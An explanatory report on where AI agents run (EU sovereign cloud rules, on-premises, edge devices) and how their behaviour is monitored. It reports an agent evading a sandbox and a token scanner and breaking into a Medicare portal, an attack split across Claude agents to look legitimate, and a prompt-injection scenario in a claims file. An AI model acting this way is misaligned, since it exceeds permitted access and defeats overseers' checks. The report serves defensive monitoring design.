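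The EU is now trying to define the term in law. On 3 June 2026 the Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA), which would set four levels of assurance for cloud services that public bodies buy. Mondaq's *European Commission’s Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* summarizes them:

| Level | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 | Storage and processing within the EU |
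| 2 | Demonstrated independence from non-EU countries, and openness about where the software comes from |
| 3 | EU ownership and control, with citizenship rules for staff, although the Commission may recognize some foreign providers |
| 4 | Full control of the software supply chain, with no interference from a non-EU country |

The first level is close to what many providers already offer as data residency, and it does not solve the CLOUD Act problem. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the act makes the stricter levels "difficult to reach" for US companies. Mondaq expects US companies' European sovereign clouds to qualify for level 2 or possibly level 3. The Commission estimates that only 1% of public services need level 4.

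European and American companies disagree about how strict the definition should be. Raconteur's *EU Cloud and AI Development Act* explains that a narrow definition based on EU ownership and immunity from foreign orders would favour European providers, while a broader one could admit joint ventures with American firms. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) notes that critics, mostly from outside the EU, consider the proposal discriminatory.

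Others think the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would change too little. Open Future's *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026) argues that the rules would probably preserve the status quo because they treat dependence on foreign providers as an information-security risk. In November, van Lanschot and Diego Solier, who lead the European Parliament's work on the proposal, warned of "sovereignty washing". They want accredited auditors to apply the same standards in every member state, according to Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026).

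Parliament and the member states still have to negotiate CADA, which the Commission hopes will be adopted in late 2027. It would mainly affect public bodies, although the Commission could later require private companies in some sectors to assess their dependence on foreign providers. Until CADA becomes law, the insurer has to judge each "sovereign" service by who owns it, who operates it and who can decrypt its data.

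### Does running the agent in-house solve the problem?

The insurer could download an open-weight model and run the whole agent on its own servers in Germany. The prompt, retrieved documents, cache, memory and logs would then stay with the insurer, as would the backups if it keeps them itself. No cloud provider would hold copies that an American court could demand. The case for on-premises hosting is strong for these copies.

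German authorities could still order the insurer itself to hand over data, as could an American court if the insurer does business in the United States. But the order would go to the insurer's lawyers, who could contest it, instead of to a supplier that might have to comply without telling the insurer.

Moving only part of the system in-house protects less. Anthropic offers to run the agent on its own service while the sandbox and its files stay on the customer's machines. The prompts still go to Anthropic's models, and Anthropic still stores the agent's long-term memory, which it copies to the sandbox for each session. The note about the policyholder's neck pain would therefore be in the United States even though the agent's commands ran in Germany.

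Edge hosting has similar limits. If the insurer's employee runs a small model on a laptop, the prompt can stay on the device. But the laptop may back up its files to an American cloud service, or the employee may take it abroad, where local authorities could seize it.

Tool calls can send data to outside companies wherever the agent runs. If the agent in the insurer's own building uses an American service to check the repair estimate, the service receives the same details as it would from a cloud agent. A web search likewise sends the same words to the search company. An in-house agent may need outside tools more often if its smaller model contains less information.

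The insurer can limit the data those tools receive. The harness could build the weather search from the place and time of the collision instead of letting the model write it. The repair service needs the car's model and the damaged parts, but not the owner's name or the doctor's letter. Fixed forms like these work for predictable requests but are less useful when the agent investigates an unusual claim and has to decide what to search for.

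To stop the remaining transfers, the insurer could buy weather records and repair prices in bulk and store them on its own servers. The agent could then handle ordinary claims without an outside connection, but staff would have to keep the data current and research unusual claims themselves.

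## What can be monitored when an agent runs in the cloud, and by whom?

When an agent runs in the cloud, several companies hold records of what it does, and each can see and stop different things. An insurer that keeps its prompts and files away from outside companies loses the chance that one of them would notice the agent misbehaving.

Behavioural monitoring means judging an agent by the sequence of its actions, because a single action often looks harmless. An insurance claims agent, for example, routinely opens policyholders' files and uploads documents. But if it opens 300 files and then uploads a large document to an unfamiliar address, it probably needs to be stopped.

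### From raw records to a decision

Suppose the insurer's agent reads a repair estimate containing a fraudster's hidden instruction to gather other people's claims and send them to a "parts supplier". A monitor needs several kinds of record to catch this. The model's text contains the hidden instruction and the reply in which the model starts to follow it. The tool calls show searches of the claims database. System events from the sandbox show a program packing the results into one file, and the network traffic shows a connection to an address the agent has never used before.

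Software then has to join these records into one session, which is difficult because each system labels its records differently. The model provider's log might identify the insurer's account, while the database log shows a username that all the claims agents share and the network log shows only the virtual machine's address. If the harness attaches the same session number to every request, the monitor can use it to match the records. Otherwise it has to match them by time, which is unreliable when many agents are working at once.

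*Securing AI Agent Systems*, Wallsten and Lam's (2026) summary of the filings to NIST, reports that several respondents considered standards for such logs underdeveloped. Tasks that several agents share are even harder to reconstruct. Li and colleagues point out that a decision may depend on messages between agents, shared files and repeated attempts, so an auditor has no single sequence to follow.

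The monitor then scores the session. The simplest method is a fixed rule, such as a limit of five policyholders' files per claim. Rules are fast and predictable, but they catch only what their author foresaw. A trained classifier, a program that has learned from labelled examples, returns a score, such as a 90% probability of data theft. A second language model can read the whole session and judge whether the actions serve the insurer's request. It handles unfamiliar situations better, but it is slower and more expensive, and the fraudster's hidden instruction could mislead it too. Wallsten and Lam report that Perplexity, CrowdStrike and others wanted at least one layer of fixed rules outside the model for this reason. Two think tanks cited attacks that got past model-level defences more than 90% of the time.

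The monitor can then allow the next action, hold it until a person has checked it, stop the session, or let the agent continue and report the session for later review. In the example, it should hold the upload because, although the searches have already happened, the files are still inside the insurer's systems.

### Blocking an action or reviewing it afterwards

An agent has to wait for a blocking check to finish before the harness carries out its action. If a task has 200 actions and each check takes half a second, the checks add 200 × 0.5 = 100 seconds. The healthcare agents described earlier would take 100 to 600 seconds to produce 200 replies, so the checks would add between 17% and 100% to the time spent waiting for the model. That delay is noticeable to a customer waiting for an answer, but not to someone who leaves an agent to work overnight.

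Operators can reduce the delay by holding only actions that are hard to undo. The monitor can check the others while the agent continues. If 20 of the 200 actions send data out, delete something or spend money, the delay falls to 10 seconds.

A monitor that judges whole sequences of actions has more to read as the task goes on. If it checks after every action in a 200-action task and rereads all the earlier actions each time, it reads 1 + 2 + … + 200 = 20,100 actions in total, compared with 200 if it reads each action once. Checking after every tenth action reduces the total to 2,100, but the agent can then take up to nine more actions after a harmful one before the monitor reads it.

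Reviewing sessions afterwards doesn't delay the agent. The reviewer can use a slower and more accurate model, compare sessions from different weeks, and search old records again after learning of a new kind of attack. But a review can't recover data that has already left the system or guarantee that a payment will be returned. Most operators will want blocking checks for irreversible actions and later review for patterns that only become visible over time.

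Developers may resist both. Lee, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Perils of Agency*, interviewed 35 IBM developers who build agents and found them hesitant about safeguards that reduced a product's value or conflicted with its schedule. The developers also lacked reliable ways to tell whether their safeguards worked.

### Who sees what

The records that a monitor needs usually belong to different organisations.

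| Who | What they see | What they usually miss | How they can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Prompts and replies, across many customers | Whether the task is authorised; effects that the harness doesn't report back to the model | Refuse to reply, or suspend the account |
| Cloud host | Machines starting and stopping, use of cloud credentials, network destinations and volumes | The purpose of the task, and the content of encrypted traffic | Freeze the virtual machine or cut its connections |
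| Customer | The task, the business records, and who may do what | Similar cases at other customers, and activity on the host beneath its own machines | Cancel the task or withdraw credentials |
| Owner of an outside system that the agent contacts | The requests that arrive | That an AI agent sent them, and why | Block the requests or take the system offline |

None of the parties in the table sees everything by default. In the insurance example, the model provider can see that the agent is collecting claims from many policyholders, but an agent doing a legitimate audit would do the same. The cloud host sees a large upload to a new address, which could be a backup. Only the insurer knows that the task concerned one collision and needed one policyholder's file, so it can recognise the theft immediately if it checks its database log. But it may not see the upload unless it also collects network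 records from the host.

Each party sees different things and can intervene in different ways. The model provider can stop the agent from choosing another action by refusing to reply, but a command already running in the sandbox continues. The cloud host can freeze that command along with the rest of the machine. It is still up to the customer to withdraw the agent's access to outside accounts, such as a mailbox.

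One company may have several of these roles. A vendor that both runs its own model and hosts the agent can match the model's text to the system events without asking anyone, but it still doesn't know the customer's business. Lee and colleagues describe a case in which a company's own cybersecurity team flagged an IT agent for trying to find and delete the root folder, which contains all the other files on a system. An outside provider might have taken this for routine cleanup.

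### An attack that the model provider detected

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a case in which the model provider's view across many sessions was decisive. In mid-September 2025 the company detected a group using Claude Code, its coding agent, to break into computer systems. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and believes the Chinese state sponsored it. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases.

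The attackers' software divided each attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and gave them to separate Claude agents so that each job looked legitimate by itself, even though the sequence was an attack. The attackers also claimed to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences. A model provider cannot easily check such a claim because it doesn't see business context like the contract between a security firm and its client.

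Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in mainly to approve the next stage. At the campaign's peak, the group's software sent thousands of requests, at several per second. Anthropic says it eventually detected the campaign because of this sustained activity. Investigators spent the next ten days working out its extent, banning accounts as they identified them, and notifying affected organisations and the authorities.

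Anthropic detected the campaign even though the attackers ran their tools on their own systems, not in a sandbox that Anthropic hosted. The detection came too late to prevent every intrusion. Anthropic has since improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and begun to develop systems that detect autonomous attacks earlier.

The model's text was also an unreliable record of what had happened. Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that turned out not to work, or presented public information as secret. An investigator with only the text could therefore overestimate the damage, and would need the victims' logs to correct the error.

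This account comes from Anthropic, which doesn't name the victims or cite outside confirmation of the attribution or the 80 to 90% estimate. Anthropic acknowledges that it could see only the group's use of Claude. The case is good evidence that central monitoring can detect a distributed attack, but it doesn't show how many such attacks go unnoticed.

### A monitor that reads the whole sequence

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an attempt to stop an agent while it is still working. The company had given some employees access to a model that could work on its own for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when they hit a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it.

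In one test, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to improve the training of a small language model. Its user told it to post the results only on Slack, the company's messaging service, but the model instead followed the competition's instructions, which were to post them on GitHub. It spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, found one and published its work. OpenAI quickly withdrew the submission, but other competitors had already seen the method and used it in their own record attempts, so a review afterwards could not have made it secret again.

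Another case shows why OpenAI stopped relying on checks of single actions. The model was trying to retrieve other systems' private solutions to a problem, and a scanner blocked it because its command contained an access token. The model split the token into two pieces, disguised them, and reassembled them only when the program ran, so the whole token never appeared in the text the scanner checked. The model's reasoning and its comments to the user explained what it was doing. A monitor that read these together with the commands could easily have recognised the evasion, but a model that concealed its intentions would be harder to catch.

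OpenAI withdrew access to the model and built a monitor that checks the whole sequence for signs that the agent is getting around a restriction. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the agent continue if the alarm was false. The user therefore makes the final decision, knowing the purpose of the task but perhaps also impatient for the result.

OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a few situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more misconduct than before, and that everything they missed was of low severity. It doesn't give counts, a false alarm rate or a figure for the delay. The model also didn't always repeat its earlier behaviour in the replays, which makes the comparison less exact.

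OpenAI also assigned the severity ratings itself, and some are open to question. In one case the monitor missed, the model logged in to its user's other machines without a good reason and tried to enter other employees' machines. In another, it issued a command to end every process it had permission to end. The low rating was partly due to luck, because the command timed out before it took effect.

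OpenAI restored limited access after the test and says it saw no serious evasion in the following weeks, but it doesn't mention any outside check. It says the first version of the monitor was deliberately conservative, and it has kept adjusting it to interrupt users less often. An ordinary business would have to make the same adjustment with fewer examples to learn from.

### The delay in the Medicare case

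OpenAI's agents were getting into outside systems that nobody had told them to enter. In an internal test in June 2026, the company asked an agent to research public spending on medicine. The agent tried to get unpublished data from an Australian health statistics agency and failed. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, early on 19 June, Australian time. Services Australia, the government agency that runs the portal, didn't notice.

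OpenAI didn't notice the incident either, although the agent was its own and it had no customer's privacy to protect. Its security team recorded the incident by 12 August, after searching the records of billions of test and training runs, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on nearly 100 pages of emails and messages that the government released to parliament. The company took another four weeks to inform the Australian authorities. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company attributed this delay to "validating and investigating the facts".

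On 10 September OpenAI emailed a public inbox for security flaw reports that Services Australia checked once a day. Staff saw the message almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. Tom's Hardware counted 84 days between the break-in and the email (*Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*). OpenAI took about eight of those twelve weeks to find the incident, so faster detection would have removed most of the delay.

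OpenAI's publication rules could make the public wait even longer. On 16 September the company introduced a framework for reporting misconduct by its models and published six cases, which did not include the Australian one. Tom's Hardware reports that cases affecting outsiders go on a "Slow Track" for security reasons, although OpenAI aims to publish an initial notice as soon as possible. Delaying publication can be sensible while a flaw is still open to attack, but that doesn't justify a delay in telling the system's owner, who needs the information to fix the flaw.

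Outsiders have checked more of this case than of the others. Services Australia and its penetration testers, who attack systems with permission to find flaws, confirmed that the portal was vulnerable. Services Australia staff also searched their own logs for anything OpenAI had left out. OpenAI said the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings and created a small test file on the server, but had not reached patients' records. A briefing for the responsible minister on 18 September also reported no evidence of such access. The government later ordered a review but published only its recommendations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), a blog post that cites the *Guardian*.

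Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the break-in, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The portal was public and constantly received requests from strangers, so the agent looked to the agency like any other visitor. OpenAI, however, had a record of what the agent was trying to do.

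In October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary committee that the company now watches its models in real time during tests. An alarm goes off if a model uses the internet in an unexpected way, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026). Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that staff can then stop the training. Kwon said this system enabled OpenAI to notify the state of New South Wales of another unauthorised access within 48 hours. That would be much faster than 84 days, but it is only one case, and the account comes from OpenAI.

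To reduce reliance on such accounts, the committee recommended placing independent experts inside the leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. In November the government accepted all 18 of its own review's recommendations, including one to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". Infobae notes that the announcement set no deadlines or penalties and didn't define when a model counts as out of control. OpenAI has said it would support mandatory reporting.

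### What zero retention protects and what it removes

The search that uncovered the Medicare break-in depended on old records, but many business customers don't want their provider to keep any. Under a zero-data-retention agreement, the provider processes prompts and replies but doesn't store them afterwards. Other contracts reduce abuse monitoring, for example by preventing the provider's staff from reading prompts that an automatic check has flagged.

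Customers have good reasons to ask for these terms. The insurer's prompts contain a doctor's letter, and a provider that keeps no copy can't lose it in a breach, expose it to an employee or hand it over under a court order. But the provider also has no copy to give an investigator who wants to know what the agent did last month.

Under zero retention, the provider can still run a classifier on each prompt as it arrives and refuse to answer, because this doesn't require storage. Since the harness resends the whole record at every turn, the classifier can also assess a long sequence within one task. It can't compare that task with an earlier one unless the provider keeps something derived from the earlier text, such as a risk score for the account.

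GTG-1002 would have been harder to investigate under such terms. The number and speed of the requests would still have stood out, because providers normally count requests for billing. But the attackers worked across sessions over several days, and Anthropic's investigators needed the content of those sessions to identify the targets and warn them.

Keeping records for a limited time preserves some of this ability, but only if the period is longer than the time it takes to discover a problem. In the Medicare case, discovery took about eight weeks. If OpenAI had deleted its records after 30 days, they would have been gone by the time anyone searched.

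A search that finds no misconduct is also less informative when records have been deleted. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of conversation records and found no similar intrusions into Australian websites, its head of safeguards told the parliamentary committee, according to Infobae. Such a search covers only the conversations a company has kept, so it can't rule out misconduct in sessions that left no record.

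The exact terms matter more than the label. A contract may let the provider keep text that its classifier has flagged, and a feature such as long-term memory has to store some data to work. Providers also have a reason to insist on keeping records for their most capable models, which can do the most damage if misused. The insurer should read the terms for each model and feature it plans to use, and check them again when it switches to a newer model.

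A customer that chooses zero retention can keep its own records. The harness handles every prompt, reply and tool call, so an insurer that runs its own harness can store the full sequence under its own rules on access and deletion. If a vendor hosts the harness, the insurer needs a way to export the records before the vendor deletes them. The insurer also needs someone to examine the records, because the provider can't review them later under zero retention.

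## What monitoring is lost when an agent runs at the edge?

A central observer can judge an agent on a laptop, phone or vehicle only by the records that leave the device. In a data centre, an agent's records travel over a fast connection that the operator maintains, but a laptop may be closed or offline, and its owner may have turned off logging.

How much monitoring is lost depends largely on where the model runs. When a coding or personal agent on a laptop calls a cloud model, the model provider can still check whatever the harness sends it and refuse to continue. But the agent might install a package that starts a background program, which then copies files to an outside address. If the installer prints only "done", the provider sees neither the program nor the copying. An employer that manages the laptop may notice the program and its connection through security software.

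If the model also runs on the laptop or phone, the prompts and replies stay there. No provider can check them, and there is no account to suspend. A central observer gets only the logs that the owner or employer has arranged to send.

When an agent runs in a vehicle, robot or factory gateway, the system's designers decide what data it sends out. *Agentic IoT* (Sevinç, Türkoğlu and Kök, 2026) describes a system with agents on devices, on nearby gateways and in the cloud. Readings, events and logs go up to the cloud, and goals, policies and commands come down. A device agent completes a cycle of sensing and acting within milliseconds, a gateway agent takes seconds, and a cloud agent may take minutes or hours. A device can therefore act many times before anything in the cloud has assessed its first action.

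| Where the agent runs | What still reaches a central observer | What usually stays on the device | Who can stop it from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop, with a cloud model | Prompts, replies and reported results | Side effects of commands, and local network traffic | The model provider, or an employer that manages the laptop |
| Laptop or phone, with its own model | Logs that the owner or employer has chosen to send | Prompts, replies, commands and results | An employer that manages the device; otherwise usually nobody |
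| Vehicle, robot or gateway | Selected readings, alarms and summaries, while there is a connection | Most raw sensor data and the model's text | The operator, while there is a connection |

### Why fewer records leave the device

A broken connection delays both the records the device sends and any order for the agent to stop. With a slow connection, the device has to send summaries instead of full records. Someone has to decide in advance what the summaries contain, so they may leave out a detail an investigator later needs.

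An operator can run the monitor on the device itself, but the monitor then competes with the agent for the same hardware. *Beyond Scaling* (Tian, Cai and colleagues, 2026) points out that on a small device every call to an additional agent uses battery power and memory and produces heat. Running a monitoring model does the same. The paper puts the speed of a language model on recent consumer chips at roughly 30 to 80 tokens per second. At that speed, a monitor that writes a 60-token verdict on each of 100 actions needs between 75 and 200 seconds to write the 6,000 tokens, plus time to read the record of each action.

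Varied hardware makes it harder to install the same monitor everywhere. Kasioulis, Symeonides and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWare*, note that chips built to speed up AI often provide little data on how programs use them, and that it is difficult to match agents' traces with machine measurements across different devices. Their software automates much of this work by installing monitoring tools on every machine. It needs login details for each one, which a factory operator has but the maker of a phone app does not.

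Updates also arrive late at the edge, and so can new monitoring rules. Ollama, a free program for running models on one's own computer, had a flaw that let a stranger read a server's memory, including access keys and other users' conversations. NewMaxx (2026) reports that the fix came out on 25 February 2026, but the release notes did not identify it as a security update. Many operators did not know they needed the new version until the security firm Cyera disclosed the flaw on 5 May, ten weeks later.

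Whoever holds the device can interfere with the logger. An owner may switch logging off to save battery power or to keep an employer from reading private messages. A thief can keep the device off the network and remove its storage. Management software and chips that reject altered programs make tampering harder, but they can't make a stolen device send its logs.

### Six hours without a connection

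Suppose a food company runs an agent on a gateway in a cold store. The agent reads 40 temperature sensors and controls the compressors. It has to keep the food below −18 °C and use as little electricity as possible. At 22:00 an excavator cuts the building's internet cable, and a technician repairs it at 04:00.

The gateway can record nearly everything in the meantime. If each sensor reports every ten seconds, the store produces 6 × 360 × 40 = 86,400 readings, or about 4 megabytes at 50 bytes each. If the agent takes one turn a minute and each turn adds 30 kilobytes of text, its 360 turns come to about 11 megabytes. The gateway can upload this in about two minutes over a connection of one megabit per second. One security camera recording at two megabits per second adds 5.4 gigabytes, which would take 12 hours to upload. The company would probably leave the video on the gateway and request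 only the parts it needs.

The agent can still adjust the compressors, postpone defrosting and sound the alarm in the building, but it can't ask an engineer at head office for approval or consult a larger model.

At 23:00 a fault makes the sensors in one room report temperatures six degrees too low. They show −24 °C, so the agent reduces the cooling to save electricity. The sensors later settle at −19 °C, which is within the limit, so no alarm sounds even though the food is at −13 °C. A monitor at head office could have compared the room with the company's other cold stores and noticed that it was using too little electricity for the temperature reported. But the monitor doesn't receive the readings until 04:00, five hours after the fault, when the food may already be unfit to sell.

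Instructions from head office also arrive late. Suppose the company learns at midnight that a contractor's password has been stolen, and cancels it. The gateway does not receive the cancellation until 04:00, so until then it still accepts the password from anyone who can reach the building's internal network.

If the company contacts every gateway once a minute, it notices almost immediately when one stops responding and can send someone to the building. But it can't tell from the lack of response whether an excavator cut the cable or an intruder unplugged it.

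### Local rules, signed logs and a safe state

Designers can prepare a device for these gaps with fixed rules that work without a connection. In the design by Sevinç and colleagues, a safety module checks each tool request against operating limits before the device carries it out, because some requests have physical effects. A rule in the cold store might require the compressors to run for a minimum time every hour, whatever the sensors report. Such a rule would have limited the damage, but only if an engineer had foreseen this kind of fault. It should also run on a separate controller that the agent can't change.

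A buffered log stores records until the connection returns. To make changes detectable, the gateway can link the entries with a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. If *e*ᵢ is the newest entry, its fingerprint is

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ)

where *h*ᵢ₋₁ is the fingerprint of the entry before it. Changing an old entry changes every later fingerprint. A security chip in the gateway signs each fingerprint together with a number from a counter that can only go up. An intruder who rewrites the log at 02:00 would need new signatures with higher numbers, and head office would notice the gap in the numbering.

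Signed logs can still be false or incomplete. The chip in the cold store would sign the wrong temperatures, and an intruder who controls the logging program can have it sign invented events from then on. A thief can destroy the gateway before it uploads anything. If the storage fills up during the outage, the gateway has to overwrite old records or stop recording new ones.

A device can also switch to a safe state when it has received no valid message from its operator for a set time. A warehouse robot can stop, but a car on a motorway has to find somewhere to pull over first, and a cold store has to keep cooling. In the cold store, the gateway could take control from the agent and run the compressors on a fixed schedule, which would waste electricity but not depend on the sensors. With a 15-minute limit, the gateway would have taken over at 22:15, well before the fault.

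If the device enters its safe state after only a short loss of connection, harmless interruptions will trigger it, but a longer time limit leaves the agent unsupervised for longer. An attacker who can block the connection can also trigger the safe state, so the operator has to be able to tolerate that state for hours.

### How many unmonitored systems are on the internet?

Many people who run models on their own machines leave them open to strangers, with no provider watching for abuse. Ollama normally accepts requests only from programs on the same computer, but changing one setting makes it accept them from anyone on the internet. SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers* describes a search for such servers with Censys, a company that scans the internet and records which machines reply.

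The two companies found 175,108 Ollama servers in 130 countries over 293 days. That total is much larger than the number online at any moment, since the scans detected 36% of the servers only once. About 23,000 servers appeared repeatedly and accounted for most of the observations. The Hacker News (2026) reported that a little over 30% of the exposed servers were in China.

About 48% of the servers advertised that their models could call tools. SentinelOne considers this the most serious risk because a stranger might get such a server to run code or reveal internal documents. But the label shows only that a model can request tools, and this kind of scan can't determine how many servers had a harness attached. At least 201 servers used standard instructions telling the model to ignore its safety training.

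Not all of these machines were at the edge. One classification of their networks put 56% of the servers with telecoms companies, including home internet providers. A second put 32% with telecoms and home networks and 32% with the largest cloud companies. The researchers could not determine the network type for 16 to 19%. Misuse is hard to stop across this mix of networks, because a cloud company can shut down a customer's machine, but a security team that finds an abused server in somebody's home may not be able to identify the owner.

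Cyera estimated in May that about 300,000 Ollama servers were exposed. The two figures don't show that the number grew, because SentinelOne counted servers over almost ten months and Cyera estimated how many were exposed at one time.

OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, is a complete agent with the same problem. It can use its owner's email, calendar and home devices, and MITRE (2026) notes that it acts across the owner's systems without continuous human oversight. Its makers designed it to run locally and recommend an encrypted tunnel for remote access.

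Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* reports 21,639 installations reachable from the internet on 31 January 2026, up from about 1,000 less than a week earlier. Censys searched for web pages with the title of the assistant's control panel. The project had changed its name twice, and the search used the two earlier names, so it would have missed any panel that already had the new one. Most installations still required an access token, so a visitor without one could see the panel but not use it. At least 30% appeared to run on Alibaba's cloud, so this count, too, includes many machines outside homes and offices.

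Later counts of exposed OpenClaw instances vary widely. SecurityScorecard found more than 40,000, as well as three serious flaws with public attack code, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (CyberDesserts, 2026) reports 63,070 on 31 March, down sharply from a February peak. But a Cato Networks researcher found almost 500,000 in a live Censys search during a security conference, according to a VentureBeat article reposted by Claw Times.

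The last two figures both come from Censys data, yet one is nearly eight times the other, possibly because they define an installation differently. The lower figure is safer to use because it includes only machines that responded to a check that day. Even by that count, tens of thousands of agents were reachable, and Claw Times points out that OpenClaw has no central switch to stop them and no way to update them all at once. Strangers were also looking for them, as the SANS Internet Storm Center found when a decoy server received 52 requests connected with OpenClaw and other AI tools between 10 March and 13 April.

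### SideKernel contains an agent but keeps few records

A developer who runs an agent on a laptop has to supply the containment and monitoring that a cloud provider might otherwise offer, and many supply neither. In the survey by Prasakis, 60% of the 35 agent users who had never tried a sandbox had never considered it, and about a quarter thought the security wasn't worth the effort.

SideKernel, which Prasakis presented in October 2026, is an attempt to make a microVM convenient enough for such people. It runs Claude Code in a sandbox on a Mac. One boundary, between the sandbox and the Mac, protects the owner's other files and programs. A second, between the sandbox and the outside world, should keep a hijacked agent from sending the project's files away or attacking other people's systems.

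Prasakis accepted some risks for convenience. SideKernel automatically shares the folder from which the developer starts it, so the agent can read, change or delete everything there. When a program in the sandbox opens a network port, SideKernel makes it available on the Mac, and a hijacked agent could use this to offer a malicious service. Claude's login details stay in a proxy outside the microVM. The developer can also block all internet traffic except the connection to Anthropic's model service. Anthropic, the most important outside observer, then still receives the model's prompts and replies.

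Prasakis compared his own product, SideKernel, with four other sandboxes in 23 tests, fixing the criteria beforehand to reduce bias. Each test checked whether a sandbox had a particular feature for sharing files, using the network or setting up the environment. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each passed 19, and the other three passed 12. None of the tests involved trying to break out of a sandbox, so the scores indicate how convenient the sandboxes are rather than how well they contain an agent.

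SideKernel doesn't yet log which files and programs the agent uses inside the sandbox or which outside addresses it contacts, though Prasakis lists both as future work. After an incident, a user would have to reconstruct events from Claude Code's history and changes to the shared folder. Docker Sandboxes was the only product in the comparison that showed the developer which domains the sandbox had looked up.

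### Why OpenAI kept its models off military devices

The loss of monitoring at the edge became an argument in a defence contract. In February 2026 the US Department of War (the Pentagon) wanted to use AI companies' models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and OpenAI then made its own agreement with the department.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a "cloud-only deployment" that excludes edge devices. One reason the company gives is that fully autonomous weapons would need a model at the edge, so keeping models in the cloud should prevent that use. The other is that cloud hosting lets OpenAI run and update its own classifiers and check independently whether the department respects the company's bans on mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated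 decisions. OpenAI employees with security clearance also work with the users. The cloud-only limit appears in OpenAI's description of the deal but not in the contract passages it published.

Critics dispute that a weapon needs a model on board. According to Hvylya, which cites *The Atlantic*, Anthropic had already rejected a similar compromise because military networks blur the distinction between cloud and edge. Drones can fly on their own but stay connected to data centres whenever possible, because the larger models there make them more capable. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* says that a small model on a drone can recognise a target while everything else happens in the cloud. A cloud model could therefore help choose the target without running on the weapon.

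According to Transformer, a source told *The Verge* that classifiers could not confirm whether a person had reviewed a decision to attack. The source also said the classifiers would not be allowed to block an action that the government considered legal.

The contract's wording also drew criticism. The contract bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Axios' *OpenAI-Pentagon deal faces same safety concerns that plagued Anthropic talks* (2026) reports a concern that the Pentagon could change this provision at will. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stood at signing. The Decoder's *OpenAI signs Pentagon deal for classified AI networks* notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asks for human "responsibility" for the use of force, while Anthropic asked for human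 "oversight". Unlike responsibility, which someone can take after an attack, oversight has to come before it.

OpenAI says that other companies relied mainly on usage policies and that its own approach is stronger. But thezvi says in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that Anthropic's earlier system for classified networks also had classifiers that could refuse requests or flag them for review.

*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that a document released in September contained a clause asking for "minimal refusal rates", which raised doubts about how freely OpenAI's safeguards can refuse requests. OpenAI says the document was a draft and that the clause, which it rejected, isn't in the signed contract. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. Whichever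 account is right, cloud hosting gives OpenAI the technical means to monitor and refuse requests, but the contract determines how far it may do so.

### The case for the edge

CSIS's *Harnessing Edge AI to Strengthen National Security* argues that running models on military devices reduces dependence on data links, which an enemy can disrupt or use to locate a command post, and shortens the time between observing something and acting on it. An agent in a mine, on a ship or in a hospital with an unreliable connection has similar needs.

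Speed matters for ordinary agents too. Tian and colleagues estimate that a task often takes 50 to 100 actions and that using a cloud model adds 200 to 500 milliseconds of network delay to each, or 10 to 50 seconds in total. That is a long wait for a simple request such as rearranging a meeting. Their position paper favours the edge, but they concede that small models still lag well behind larger ones on open-ended scientific reasoning and loosely specified programming, and recover less reliably from their own mistakes. They therefore want a lightweight component on the device to detect when an agent is drifting from its task, which would also serve as a local monitor.

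Privacy may be the strongest reason to run agents at the edge. If a thousand people keep their agents' data on their own phones, a thief has to attack each phone separately, whereas one breach of a cloud service could expose everyone's data. Central monitoring weakens this advantage, because an employer that collects full logs from a thousand laptops creates the kind of store that thieves look for. The employer can reduce the risk by collecting only alarms and leaving the full logs on each device, but then it loses a device's logs if the device disappears.

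A hijacked agent at the edge may also do less damage. The agent in the cold store controls one building's compressors, and it can't harm the company's other stores unless its gateway has access to them. An agent on a laptop can usually reach much more.

This protection is weaker against a flaw that many devices share. SentinelOne found the same compressed model format on 48% of the Ollama servers, and the three most common model families were the same under each of the researchers' counting methods. An attacker who found a weakness in that format could use it against tens of thousands of separately owned machines, and each operator would see only its own part of the attack.

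## Why is real-time behavioural monitoring difficult on premises?

A company that runs agents on its own servers could record everything they do. It controls the model server, harness, sandbox and network, so it can log every prompt, reply, command and connection without asking a vendor. The records also travel over the company's own network, so a monitor can receive them within seconds, unlike records from a gateway that has lost its connection.

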